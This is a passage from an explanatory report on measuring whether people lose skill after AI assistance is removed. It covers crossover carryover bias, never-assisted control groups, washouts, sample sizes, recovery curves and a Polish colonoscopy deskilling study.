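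Rewards may have influenced those choices. The Middlebury students knew they would be tested, and each correct answer earned them a ticket in a draw for $100 prizes, while Liu and colleagues paid people the same regardless of how well they did. But the Turkish students apparently copied even though their grades were at stake, so rewards cannot be the whole explanation.

The control group's work probably matters too. If it closely resembles the test, as it did in the Turkish school, people who let an AI do it miss useful practice. At Middlebury, the control group spent more than half its time writing, which is little preparation for multiple-choice questions, so students who wrote less missed little that would have helped them on that test. However, the AI group also wrote better essays a week later, which this explanation does not predict. In the Othello study, the control group practised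 what the test required, but for only one game, so there was little practice to miss. None of these experiments varied the control group's activity, so its role remains conjecture.

None of the four newer studies tested people on work they already did expertly. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Autor and colleagues that came closer. In it, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Experience may therefore protect people's unaided performance, or help them learn from what an assistant produces. Most of the assistants in these studies helped only when asked, and in the puzzle experiments people also had to pay for the help. A checker that flags passages before the reviewer has read them gives its help free and unasked, and leaves the reviewer no time to work alone first.

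## What a sound comparison requires: order, controls and sample size

Experts are scarce, so a researcher studying working reviewers has a reason to test each one twice, once with the checker and once without. Medical researchers call this a crossover trial. Because it compares people with themselves, it can in theory match the precision of a trial with separate groups and twice as many people, as Li, Yu and colleagues (2015) explain in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*. Half of the participants have the help first and half have it second, so that practice and tiredness affect both conditions equally. This counterbalancing works well for many treatments, but it is not enough for a withdrawal test, because any dependence the checker creates lowers the unaided scores only of the people who used it first.

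### Half of the carryover stays in the estimate

Let *a* be the reviewers' average unaided accuracy in the first period. The checker adds τ points while reviewers have it. Working in the second period adds π points, for instance through practice. Carryover from aided work into later unaided work adds λ points, so dependence means λ is negative.

| Group | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
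| Aided first | *a* + τ | *a* + π + λ |
| Unaided first | *a* | *a* + π + τ |

The usual crossover estimate of the help's benefit subtracts each person's unaided score from their aided score, averages the differences within each group, and then averages the two groups:

aided first: (*a* + τ) − (*a* + π + λ) = τ − π − λ

unaided first: (*a* + π + τ) − *a* = τ + π

average of the two: τ − λ/2

Counterbalancing cancels the period effect π, but half of λ remains because λ occurs in only one of the two groups. If λ is −6 points, the estimate overstates the checker's benefit by 3 points.

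The reviewers in the earlier example fit this pattern, with *a* = 75, τ = 15, π = 3 and λ = −6. The aided-first group scores 90% and then 72%, and the unaided-first group scores 75% and then 93%. Both groups score 18 points higher with the checker than without it, so the results from the two orders seem to agree, but the checker adds only 15 points. Each point of accuracy that reviewers lose by depending on the checker adds half a point to its apparent benefit.

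Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, illustrate the problem with an invented opioid painkiller. People who take the drug first and then switch to a placebo suffer withdrawal pain, while people who start with the placebo do not. This raises pain in the placebo period, so the drug looks better by comparison, just as the checker does. Ho and Min's own formula implies this error, but in their story the trial leads to the opposite one, the conclusion that the drug makes pain worse.

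*Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that the two-order estimate is unbiased only if average carryover is the same in both orders. If carryover differs, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

### A group that never has the help

Comparing only the two groups' unaided scores mixes dependence with practice, because one group did its unaided work second and the other did it first. The aided-first group scores 72% unaided and the unaided-first group scores 75%, a difference of −3 points, which corresponds to (*a* + π + λ) − *a*, or π + λ. If practice had been worth 6 points instead of 3, the two groups would have had equal unaided scores, and the comparison would not have shown the dependence.

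A control group that never receives assistance solves this. It scores *a* in the first period and *a* + π in the second. Subtracting its second-period score from that of the aided-first group gives (*a* + π + λ) − (*a* + π) = λ, which is the 6-point shortfall in the earlier example.

Comparing the same two groups in the first period also gives an unbiased estimate of the checker's benefit, 90 − 75 = 15 points, because nobody has yet had any help that could carry over. A study with an aided-first group and a never-assisted group can therefore measure both τ and λ without an unaided-first group. Adding an unaided-first group may still make reviewers more willing to take part, because its members also get to use the tool.

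Ho and Min point out that a two-order design never shows what people would do without treatment in both periods. They suggest randomising again before the second period, which produces all four sequences. Trattner uses the term "tool-removal cost" for the second-period difference between people who have the checker in both periods and those who have it only in the first. An employer might want to know this when planning for an outage.

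The two orders alone are enough to estimate λ if the checker's benefit is the same in both periods. The aided-first group's scores add up to 2*a* + τ + π + λ and the unaided-first group's to 2*a* + τ + π, so the difference is λ. In the example, the totals are 162 and 168. But suppose practice leaves less for the checker to add, so that it is worth 15 points in the first period and 12 in the second. The unaided-first group then scores 90% in its second period, the totals are 162 and 165, and the difference shows only half of the dependence.

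The difference in totals is also noisy, because it compares different people and each total adds two scores that both reflect the person's ability. Suppose each group has 20 reviewers, scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and any two scores from the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.7. The standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is then 5.8 points for the difference in totals and 3.2 points for the difference between the aided-first and never-assisted groups' second-period scores. If every reviewer also took a baseline test before anyone had the checker, comparing changes from baseline would reduce the 3.2 points to 2.4.

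Researchers sometimes use the difference in totals as a preliminary test for carryover. If the test shows no significant carryover, they analyse both periods together; otherwise, they keep only the first. Liu and Zhang examined this practice with data from a survey experiment in which 453 people gave their views on government spending, once on "welfare" and once on "assistance to the poor". The survey had an 80% chance of detecting a wording effect of 0.20 points on a three-point scale, but carryover had to reach 0.34 points to have the same chance of being detected. When Liu and Zhang simulated carryover by subtracting 0.20 points from one group's second answers, the preliminary test did not detect it.

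Choosing the analysis in this way also makes the results look more certain than they are. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true effect 95% of the time. In Liu and Zhang's calculations for this survey, the intervals from the two-step procedure contained it 92% of the time when there was no carryover difference, and as little as 43% of the time when the difference was 0.19 points.

Crossovers can still show whether a tool helps. Liu and Zhang endorse them for that purpose, provided that researchers justify their assumption about carryover and report how much of it would overturn the result. In eight papers with significant effects, the estimated carryover difference averaged about a third of the main estimate, and it would have had to exceed the main estimate to make the typical result non-significant. The reviewer example is similar, since 6 points of carryover is a third of the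 18-point estimate. An employer could safely conclude from it that the checker helps, but would learn little about dependence.

Many researchers who use crossovers pay little attention to carryover. Li, Yu and colleagues found that only 14 of 83 crossover trials of treatments for glaucoma and raised eye pressure tried to account for carryover in their analysis. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (2024), a review of 67 experiments, found that about 3% modelled it.

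### Which cases serve as the baseline

A withdrawal test has a fixed order, since reviewers must have the help before they can lose it, but researchers can vary which case set comes first. If a researcher has two sets of verified reports, X and Y, and Y is 4 points harder, half of the reviewers in each group should take X as the baseline and Y as the final test, and the other half should take Y first and X last.

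In the running example, the aided group's real change from baseline is −3 points. Reviewers who take X and then Y appear to fall by 7 points, and those who take Y and then X appear to gain 1 point. These average to −3 because the difference in difficulty between X and Y cancels. The same happens in the control group, where apparent changes of −1 and +7 average to the real gain of 3.

With a control group, the estimate of dependence would be the same even without this precaution. If everyone took X and then Y, the aided group would appear to fall by 7 points and the control group by 1, still a difference of 6. But the aided group's fall from baseline would appear to be more than twice its true size.

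Swapping the sets also helps if they are difficult in different ways. Set Y might contain more wrong citations, which the checker usually catches, so reviewers who have used the checker may be out of practice at finding them. The gap between the groups would then be wider on Y than on X. Using both sets at the end keeps the result from depending entirely on one of them. The cases in the aided phase should come from a separate pool, to avoid the overlap between practice and final problems in Liu and colleagues' fractions experiments.

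In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) asked 60 computer science students to do two 20-minute programming tasks, one with ChatGPT and one without, while sensors recorded signals such as brain activity and eye movements. One task involved how a phone chooses its connection, and the other an online shopping cart. Students in the pilot generally found the phone task more demanding. To balance the tasks and the order of help, the researchers used four sequences, so that each task came first and second equally often, both with and without ChatGPT.

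This kept the harder task from putting either condition at a disadvantage, but it could not isolate carryover, because no students did both tasks without ChatGPT. Burelli and colleagues acknowledge that such effects are hard to disentangle in programming experiments. Also, 49 of the 60 students used AI every day, so even those who began without ChatGPT were working without a familiar kind of help. It may already be too late to get a true baseline for general-purpose chatbots.

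### Why a washout removes the effect of interest

Crossover trials often include a washout, a gap between the two conditions that lets the effects of the first one fade. In radiology, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans, and its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends how manufacturers should test whether the software helps the doctors who read the scans. If doctors will read the same scans more than once, it recommends a gap of at least four weeks between sessions so that they don't remember what they saw. Manufacturers who want a different gap should provide data to support it.

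In the guidance's crossover design, researchers randomly divide the scans into two halves. In the first session, doctors read one half without the software and the other half with it. After the washout, they swap the halves, so they read every scan both ways. If doctors are more alert in one session, both conditions benefit equally.

For the FDA's purpose, memory of the cases and any lingering effect of the software are both nuisances. In a withdrawal test, using new cases prevents memory from affecting the results, and the lingering effect is what researchers want to measure. If reviewers lose 6 points when the checker is removed and recover after four weeks of working alone, a test after a four-week washout will give λ = 0. That result will be correct for that day, but it won't reflect the month in which reviewers overlooked more errors than they would have if they had never used the checker.

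The comparison also depends on what reviewers do during the gap. Four weeks of unaided reviewing gives them practice that they would not get on holiday. If they return to their normal jobs and use the checker every day, they will forget the test cases but will still be exposed to the help.

A washout period can't fix a crossover design if the loss of skill is permanent. Li, Yu and colleagues warn against crossovers when the first treatment permanently changes the participant, as a vaccine can. Permanent deskilling would be such a change. A researcher who relies on a washout assumes that the checker has no lasting effect on skill, so the study can't be good evidence that it has none.

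*Disadvantages*, a page from Penn State's online statistics course, recommends dealing with unequal carryover through long washouts or through designs that can separate it from the treatment effect, rather than correcting for it statistically afterwards. Only designs of the second kind suit a withdrawal test, and the simplest way to separate the two effects is to include a control group that never has AI assistance.

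The FDA also describes a method without a washout, in which doctors read each scan alone and then immediately look at it again with the software's marks. This shows what the software adds at that moment, but the unaided reading may suffer because doctors know that help is coming. The FDA suggests withholding the marks on a random share of the scans and telling doctors which ones only after they have answered. A similar arrangement could discourage reviewers from rushing through the unaided part of a test, but it would not measure dependence unless some of the reviewers had never used the checker.

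### How many cases and how many reviewers

The number of cases matters most when each one gives only a yes or a no. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, discuss a colonoscopy study in which the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in procedures without AI after doctors had begun using it in others. To detect a change from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, a study needs approximately this many independent cases in each period:

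n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the chosen significance level and power. For the colonoscopy figures, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.377 / 0.0036, or about 820 cases before and 820 after. Because the formula divides by the square of the change, detecting a smaller change takes many more cases. A fall half as large, to 25.4%, would need about 3,400 cases in each period.

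Those figures are for a simple before-and-after comparison. A control group adds two more rates to estimate, each with its own chance error. To detect a 6-point fall relative to a control group whose rate stayed at 28.4%, a study would need about 1,700 cases per period in each group, or 6,800 in total instead of 1,640. This may explain why researchers who rely on existing records are tempted to omit a control group, but without one they can't separate dependence from everything else that changed.

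The word "independent" matters in this calculation. Cases that the same person judges are not fully independent, because some people will lose more accuracy than others when the help disappears. Suppose that ten reviewers have an accuracy of about 80%, and that their true individual changes vary around the average with a standard deviation of 5 points. If each judges *m* cases in each phase, the standard error of their average change is:

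standard error = √{[0.05² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / *m*] / 10}

The term 0.05² comes from real differences between reviewers, and the other term comes from chance in which cases each one gets right. Adding cases shrinks only the second term. Multiplying the standard error by 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84) gives the smallest average change the study can detect with 80% power.

| Reviewers | Cases each per phase | Total judgments per phase | Smallest detectable average change |
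|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 6.7 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 4.7 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 4.7 points |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 3.3 points |

Giving ten reviewers ten times as many cases improves the study about as much as doubling the number of reviewers, but takes five times as many judgments. Even with unlimited cases, a study with ten reviewers could not reliably detect an average change smaller than about 4.4 points. These figures are slightly optimistic for small groups, because the study must also use those few people to estimate how much reviewers vary. Using a t-test to account for this raises the first two results to roughly 7.5 and 5.3 points.

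The table also leaves out the control group. A study would need about 25 reviewers with the checker and 25 without to detect the 6-point dependence in the running example, assuming 100 cases per phase and the same variation in both groups. Many employers don't have 50 people who do the same specialised work. Online experiments can recruit more people but often test each one on only a few cases. Liu and colleagues' second fractions experiment had 585 people but only three final problems each.

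If every reviewer judges the same reports, an unusually tricky set will affect all of them, and adding reviewers will not average out the error. Swapping the baseline and final sets helps, but the result may still depend on the kinds of reports in the pool. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to justify the number of readers and the number of cases, and to report margins of error that allow for variation among both readers and cases. Studies that use d′ instead of accuracy need separate calculations because small tests measure d′ imprecisely.

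### Introducing the tool team by team

An employer that has bought a checker may refuse to keep it from half of the staff indefinitely. Gan and Gan propose a stepped-wedge design, in which teams get the checker in a random order. Every team eventually gets it, and the teams still waiting serve as controls. Researchers measure everyone's unaided accuracy before the rollout and again at regular intervals, removing the checker for each test from the teams that have it.

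The following example shows three teams' unaided accuracy on tests given three months apart. Practice raises accuracy by 1 point every three months, and each three months of using the checker lowers it by 2 points.

| Team | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, gets the checker after test 1 | 75% | 74% | 73% | 72% |
| B, gets the checker after test 2 | 75% | 76% | 75% | 74% |
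| C, gets the checker after test 3 | 75% | 76% | 77% | 76% |

At test 3, team C has not yet had the checker. Team B is 2 points behind team C after three months of use, and team A is 4 points behind team C after six months. The staggered start therefore shows how dependence grows with exposure, which a single before-and-after comparison cannot separate from the passage of time. Gan and Gan stress that the analysis must account for calendar time, because later tests always include more teams with the tool. In this example, practice raises everyone's scores over the same months, so ignoring time would understate the harm.

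Teams that already have the checker are poor controls for teams that have just received it, because their scores may still be falling. Between tests 2 and 3, teams A and B both fall by 1 point, so comparing them would wrongly suggest that the checker had no effect on team B. Comparing team B with team C, which gained 1 point, gives the correct effect, a loss of 2 points.

By test 4, every team has used the checker, so no temporary controls remain. A team that had never used it would have scored 78%, so team A's dependence is 6 points, but the gap between teams A and C is only 4 points. To measure long-term effects, an employer would have to make some teams wait longer for the checker, which would be close to running an ordinary trial with a control group.

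A real study would need many more than three teams. Reviewers in the same team share managers, habits and types of work, so a hundred reviewers in four teams provide much less information than a hundred assigned individually. Teams also talk to each other, so those still waiting for the checker may pick up new habits from colleagues who have it. Gan and Gan suggest randomising whole clusters of teams to limit this, which further reduces the number of separate units. They also propose randomly giving some staff extra training, to see whether replacing lost practice prevents a decline.

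Gan and Gan warn that an employer can't establish the cause of poor reviewing just by studying days when the checker happens to fail. A system change or an unusually difficult batch of work may stop the checker and also make errors harder to find.

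## Lost skill or temporary adjustment: reading the recovery curve

A well-controlled test can show that reviewers score 6 points below the never-assisted control group after losing the checker. But their employer can't decide from that result whether to retrain them or just wait, because the choice depends on the cause of the shortfall, and there are at least six possible causes.

| Possible cause | What would reveal it |
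|---|---|
| Reviewers lost skill they once had | They stay below their own baseline in delayed tests, on equally hard cases and with pay for correct answers |
| Reviewers missed skill they would have gained | They hold their baseline while the control group improves |
| Reviewers try less hard | They skip more cases, and the gap narrows when pay depends on accuracy |
| Reviewers expect a case to take less time than it does | They predict short times, stop early, and improve when they have to spend longer |
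| Reviewers object more or less readily than before | Hits and false alarms rise or fall together, while d′ stays the same |
| The changed screen disrupts their work | People who lose a useless panel also do worse, and the gap closes within a few cases |

People skip cases they cannot do as well as cases they don't want to work on, so the higher skip rates that Liu and colleagues found could reflect either inability or low effort. To separate the two, researchers could offer a random half of each group a bonus for every correct answer in the unaided test. If the gap between groups is 6 points without the bonus and 2 points with it, low effort probably accounts for about 4 of the 6. In their second puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues paid everyone 18 cents for each puzzle solved in the final unaided phase. The people who had previously had cheap help were still slower than the control group,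 so low effort is a less likely explanation there.

Liu and colleagues suggest that an assistant that answers in seconds changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder than it used to. They did not test this, but a small diary study by Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, found signs of it. Ten frequent users in South Korea went without language models for four working days. They often underestimated how long tasks would take, put some off until the study ended, and accepted lower quality in their reading and writing. One stopped polishing emails to a professor. Oh and colleagues attribute these problems to working habits formed around AI rather than to lost skill, but the participants said that AI had held back their skills. Nobody scored their work, so the study cannot show which explanation is right.

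To look for this among reviewers, researchers could ask them to predict how long each report will take, and then time them. They could also set a minimum time per report, which should help reviewers who misjudge the time more than those who have stopped trying, who can just wait until the time is up.

Reviewers who become less willing to object can also seem to have lost skill. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, reviewers who have just lost a very good checker catch 50.6% of errors if they wrongly reject 20% of sound items, but only 21.5% if they wrongly reject 5%. Their ability to tell errors from sound items is about the same in both cases (d′ ≈ 0.86). Reviewers might become this reluctant to object once they no longer have flags to prompt them.

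This explanation does not fit the decline that Rani and colleagues reported. Over the four weeks, people's accuracy just after using the chatbot fell on fake news items but hardly changed on real ones. If they had only become more willing to believe what they saw, their accuracy on real items should have risen.

Reviewers may do worse without AI for several reasons at once, and the effects probably fade at different speeds. People may get used to a new screen within minutes, while relearning a skill could take weeks. Researchers can therefore learn more by following reviewers as they keep working without AI.

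### A lasting part and a temporary part

A recovery curve plots unaided accuracy against the time or the number of cases since the help ended. Part of any rise comes from ordinary practice. In Wu and colleagues' second experiment, the 75 people who never used the AI went from 2.03 correct placements a minute in the first phase to 3.86 in the last, in a session of about an hour. People who had just lost an assistant could improve that quickly and still never catch up with the control group. The curve should therefore be read by how far they trail that group at the same stage.

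A simple model splits the shortfall after *n* unaided cases into two parts:

shortfall = L + D·exp(−*n*/*k*)

L is the part of the shortfall that lasts. D is the temporary part when the help ends, and *k* is the number of cases it takes for that part to fall to about 37% of D. If L is 2 points, D is 6 points and *k* is 50 cases, the shortfall starts at 8 points, drops to 4.2 after 50 cases and 2.8 after 100, and is close to 2 after 200.

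A test score averages over part of this curve. Over the first *N* cases, the average is:

average shortfall = L + D × (*k*/*N*) × [1 − exp(−*N*/*k*)]

This gives a shortfall of about 7 points over the first 20 cases and about 3 points over the first 300. Two research teams could test the same reviewers and report shortfalls that differ by more than a factor of two just because one test was longer.

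Very different groups can also get the same score on a short test. In this table, *k* is 50 wherever there is a temporary part.

| Group | L | D | First 20 cases | First 300 cases | Cases 201 to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting and temporary | 2 | 6 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Temporary only | 0 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Lasting only | 7 | 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Reviewers whose performance drops only temporarily when AI assistance is withdrawn need a few weeks to readjust, while those who have only a lasting loss of skill need retraining. The two groups cannot be distinguished with a 20-case test, and two tests are too few to fit the recovery curve because it has three unknowns.

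The late part of the curve matters most for deskilling, but measuring it precisely takes many judgments. With 25 reviewers in each group, random variation in which cases they get right gives a margin of error of about 5 points on the first 20 cases and 2.4 points on cases 201 to 300. A lasting loss of 2 points would be hard to tell from no loss, even with 5,000 judgments on those later cases.

The curve shows how long a shortfall lasts, but not what causes it. L could reflect practice the aided reviewers never had, or a lasting habit of working less hard. D could include skill that reviewers lost and quickly relearned. The exponential shape is just a convenient assumption. In Gan and Gan's simulation, detection climbs from 21.5% to 71.5% over ten periods without the checker, but only because the organisation begins rebuilding its reviewers' skills at once.

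*The enrichment paradox* (2026), which presents a mathematical model of dependence on AI, shows the risk of inferring a curve from one number. Bastani and colleagues found that students who had used the unrestricted chatbot for four sessions scored 17% lower than other students. The paper converts this gap into a "forgetting rate" of 0.047 per session. A steady loss at that rate leaves exp(−4 × 0.047), or 83%, after four sessions, which matches the 17% gap because the rate was calculated from it. The match is no evidence that the students forgot anything. They were compared with other students, not with their own earlier results, so they may never have learned the material.

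### Testing is also practice

The main difficulty with a recovery curve is that every unaided test gives people unaided practice. The measurement may cause the recovery it records.

Suppose that the reviewers with L = 2, D = 6 and *k* = 50 take a 50-case test as soon as they lose the checker, spend a month on other duties, and then take another 50-case test. Suppose too that they recover only by working on unaided cases. Their shortfall averages 5.8 points on the first test and 3.4 on the second. The improvement comes entirely from practice on the first test's 50 cases, though it looks like an effect of the month away.

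Researchers can detect this by randomly varying the delay before each person's *first* unaided test. In the example, reviewers who take their first test after a month still have a shortfall of 5.8 points, which shows that time alone brought no recovery. The 2.4-point difference between them and the reviewers taking their second test is the effect of having taken the first. In his protocol, Trattner would randomly choose who takes an early test and leave the others untested until the delayed one, for example 7 to 14 days later. He also recommends longer follow-ups for professional work, because a test after one week cannot show that an effect lasts for months.

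This design needs a larger sample because each person has only one first test. A study with two groups, four delays and 25 reviewers per group at each delay would need 200 reviewers.

Researchers also have to control what people do during the delay. In *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) gave undergraduates the same kind of AI-assisted exercise and lesson, then randomly assigned them to different ways of practising over seven weeks. How well their learning lasted depended on how that practice was structured. As with a washout, researchers can isolate the effect of time only if reviewers do no reviewing during the delay, with or without the checker.

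Withholding feedback until the last test slows relearning, though people can still improve without being told the answers. Wu and colleagues showed the solution after every puzzle, which probably contributed to the rapid improvement in their experiment. Working reviewers usually hear about some of their mistakes, so a test without feedback may understate how quickly they would recover at work.

Giving a control group the same tests lets researchers subtract the improvement that anyone would get from taking them, but not the extra improvement of people who have more to regain. In the example above, the control group takes both tests, and the shortfall still shrinks from 5.8 to 3.4 points. Researchers therefore need both the control group and the random delays.

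Gan and Gan propose estimating how much skill survives from one period to the next by relating each person's score to their previous score and to their practice and training in between. Random measurement error in the scores makes skill look less durable than it is. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures a d′ of 1.65 with a standard error of about 0.25. Gan and Gan therefore propose scoring each test in two independent halves and using one half to correct for the error in the other.

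### How fast unused skills fade

Research on disuse gives a rough idea of how quickly a person could lose a skill. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations per month without use. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after about 13 months.

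If reviewers' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the earlier sample-size example, that rate is 0.8 points a month, and a 6-point loss would take more than seven months of complete disuse. At that rate, ordinary decay cannot explain the gaps that Liu and colleagues found after about ten minutes with an assistant. Missed practice, lower effort or changed expectations are much more likely explanations.

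The figures may not carry over to reviewing. The dissertation behind the meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), includes only skills that people show through a physical action, which rules out judging whether a report is correct. Mental skills may fade faster. Gan and Gan cite a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues that found faster decay in cognitive tasks and tasks scored on accuracy than in physical ones. A later meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, also links greater decay to longer disuse and heavier mental demands.

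Reviewers with a checker, however, still read reports and make decisions, so they probably lose practice mainly in the parts of the job that the checker does for them. Their overall skill might fade more slowly than these studies suggest, but their ability to find the kinds of error that the checker usually flags might fade just as fast.

Relearning is not always quick. Tatel describes research in which simple refresher exercises often failed to restore tank crews' lost skills. The 2025 meta-analysis also warns researchers to separate what people have retained from what they relearn during the test, and to allow for people trading speed against accuracy.

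### The few AI studies with more than one test

Few studies measure unaided work more than once after AI help, and most of those do so only twice. None yields a usable estimate of L, D and *k*.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students did programming tasks with or without AI. The AI group scored 89% on the tasks and the others scored 69%. On a quiz about the content immediately afterwards, taken without AI, the AI group scored 41% and the others 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%. The gap was present from the first quiz and stayed about the same size, as we would expect if the AI group had never taken in the material. But two days is a short time, and the first quiz may have helped both groups remember.

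In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, the AI group's lead over the control group roughly halved within a week. Both groups' average scores fell, the control group's from 56.9% to 50.0% and the AI group's by more, though some of the fall may reflect different questions because the later test was longer. A gap can therefore narrow because one group forgets faster or because the other recovers.

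The longest follow-up with a control group comes from Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), *When ChatGPT is gone*. They randomly assigned 61 students to do creative tasks for five days with or without ChatGPT, then tested everyone without it the next day and again about a month later. The former ChatGPT users did about as well as the control group both times, but with some 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a loss of less than half a standard deviation. After a month, the former users' ideas still resembled one another more than the control group's did, a difference that creativity ratings alone would not have revealed. The two groups' ideas had been equally varied at the start.

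Rani and colleagues tested people at the start and end of sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. Between the first session and the last, accuracy at the end of a session, just after AI use, fell by 15.3 points, while accuracy at the start fell by only 6.8. The researchers infer that people partly recovered between sessions. That is possible, but the 95% interval for the smaller fall runs from a gain of 1.7 points to a loss of 15.3, so accuracy at the start may have fallen as much as accuracy at the end. The researchers also acknowledge that people may have been tired by the end of a session.

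Italy's data protection authority created something like a national withdrawal test when it blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare developers in Italy with those in Austria and France. Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half for two business days and then returned to normal.

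This apparent recovery was very fast, possibly because many developers regained access to ChatGPT instead of learning to work without it. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose in Italy over the same days. Kreitmeir and Raschky think the time spent evading the ban probably caused the dip in the first place.

Other analyses of the ban found different results. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that productivity was 6.4% lower during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) reports no systematic effect on experienced developers' overall output, while less experienced developers were about 10% *more* likely to produce something in the first two business days. These studies measured how much people produced, which is weak evidence of how accurately they would judge someone else's work.

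A recent experiment on loneliness comes closer to the design a recovery curve needs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants, and participants answered short surveys almost daily, with a follow-up two weeks after the experiment ended. Researchers could use the same set-up to give people small batches of verified cases on randomly chosen days.

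The study by Zhao and colleagues would need two changes to measure dependence. It would need a separate control group that had never used AI, because the participants who gave up AI for one day soon went back to it. It would also need to retain more participants, since only 442 of the 625 responded at the follow-up. If the people who struggle most without AI are the most likely to drop out, the late part of the curve will show a recovery that did not happen.

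## What happened when experienced clinicians worked without AI

Most of the experiments described so far tested students, online recruits or people new to a task. The most direct measurements of experts come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel, inspects the lining while withdrawing it, and removes growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Some clinics now use computer-aided detection, software that analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor decides whether each box marks a real polyp. The software is much like the checker in the reviewer example, except that its flags appear while the doctor is still looking.

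Clinics already record what each doctor finds, so researchers can study hundreds of real procedures without setting an exam. They usually measure the adenoma detection rate, as in the earlier sample-size example. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

The detection rate doesn't measure unaided accuracy, because nobody knows which patients had adenomas that the doctor missed. Suppose 40% of patients have an adenoma and a doctor finds one in 70% of those patients, which gives a detection rate of 28%. The rate will drop to about 22% if the doctor finds adenomas in only 55% of the patients who have them, or if the doctor works as well as ever but only 31% of patients have one. The records don't show which of the two happened, and much of the argument about these studies is over that question.

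### A six-point fall in Poland

Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 for a trial of AI in cancer screening. The trial randomly assigned AI by date, and the processor switched on or off automatically to match. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) later examined records of diagnostic colonoscopies (those outside the screening programme) from about three months on either side of the software's introduction. It excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction, when the doctors were still getting used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

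| Procedures | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, on days without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, on days with it | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma (the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one) were 0.69 times what they had been (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89).

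This study allows two of the three subtractions described at the start. The 2.9-point gap between days with and without AI estimates what the software added at the time. Random dates make that comparison fair, although a gap of this size could be chance. The 6-point fall is a comparison with baseline, which the random dates do not make fair, because every "before" procedure took place in autumn and every "after" procedure in winter. The third subtraction, which estimates dependence, requires a never-assisted control, and the study had none.

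Detection on AI days was also lower than it had been before anyone had AI, though this could also be chance (odds ratio 0.80, interval 0.63 to 1.02). Dependence could explain the drop, because a doctor who searches less carefully will miss things that the software also fails to flag. But a change in patients or working conditions could also have lowered detection on days with and without AI.

Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from the same numbers that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI. In many such trials, AI has raised detection compared with unaided colonoscopy. If the doctors in those trials also used AI on other patients, dependence may have lowered their unaided detection rate, which is the same carryover problem that affects crossover trials.

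A decline in clinicians' unaided performance probably doesn't fully explain AI's apparent benefit. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, compared 42 randomly chosen US veterans' facilities that received AI with 97 that continued as usual. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The small decline at the control facilities can't account for the gain at those with AI.

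### Patients, workload and inspection time

Patients in the later Polish period were slightly younger than those in the earlier one, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and 45% were men, up from 38%. Doctors find more adenomas in men, so that change should have raised the detection rate. The lower age should have reduced it, but not by enough to explain the six-point fall. The doctors found an adenoma in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points to produce a fall that large. Adjusting for the recorded differences barely changed the result.

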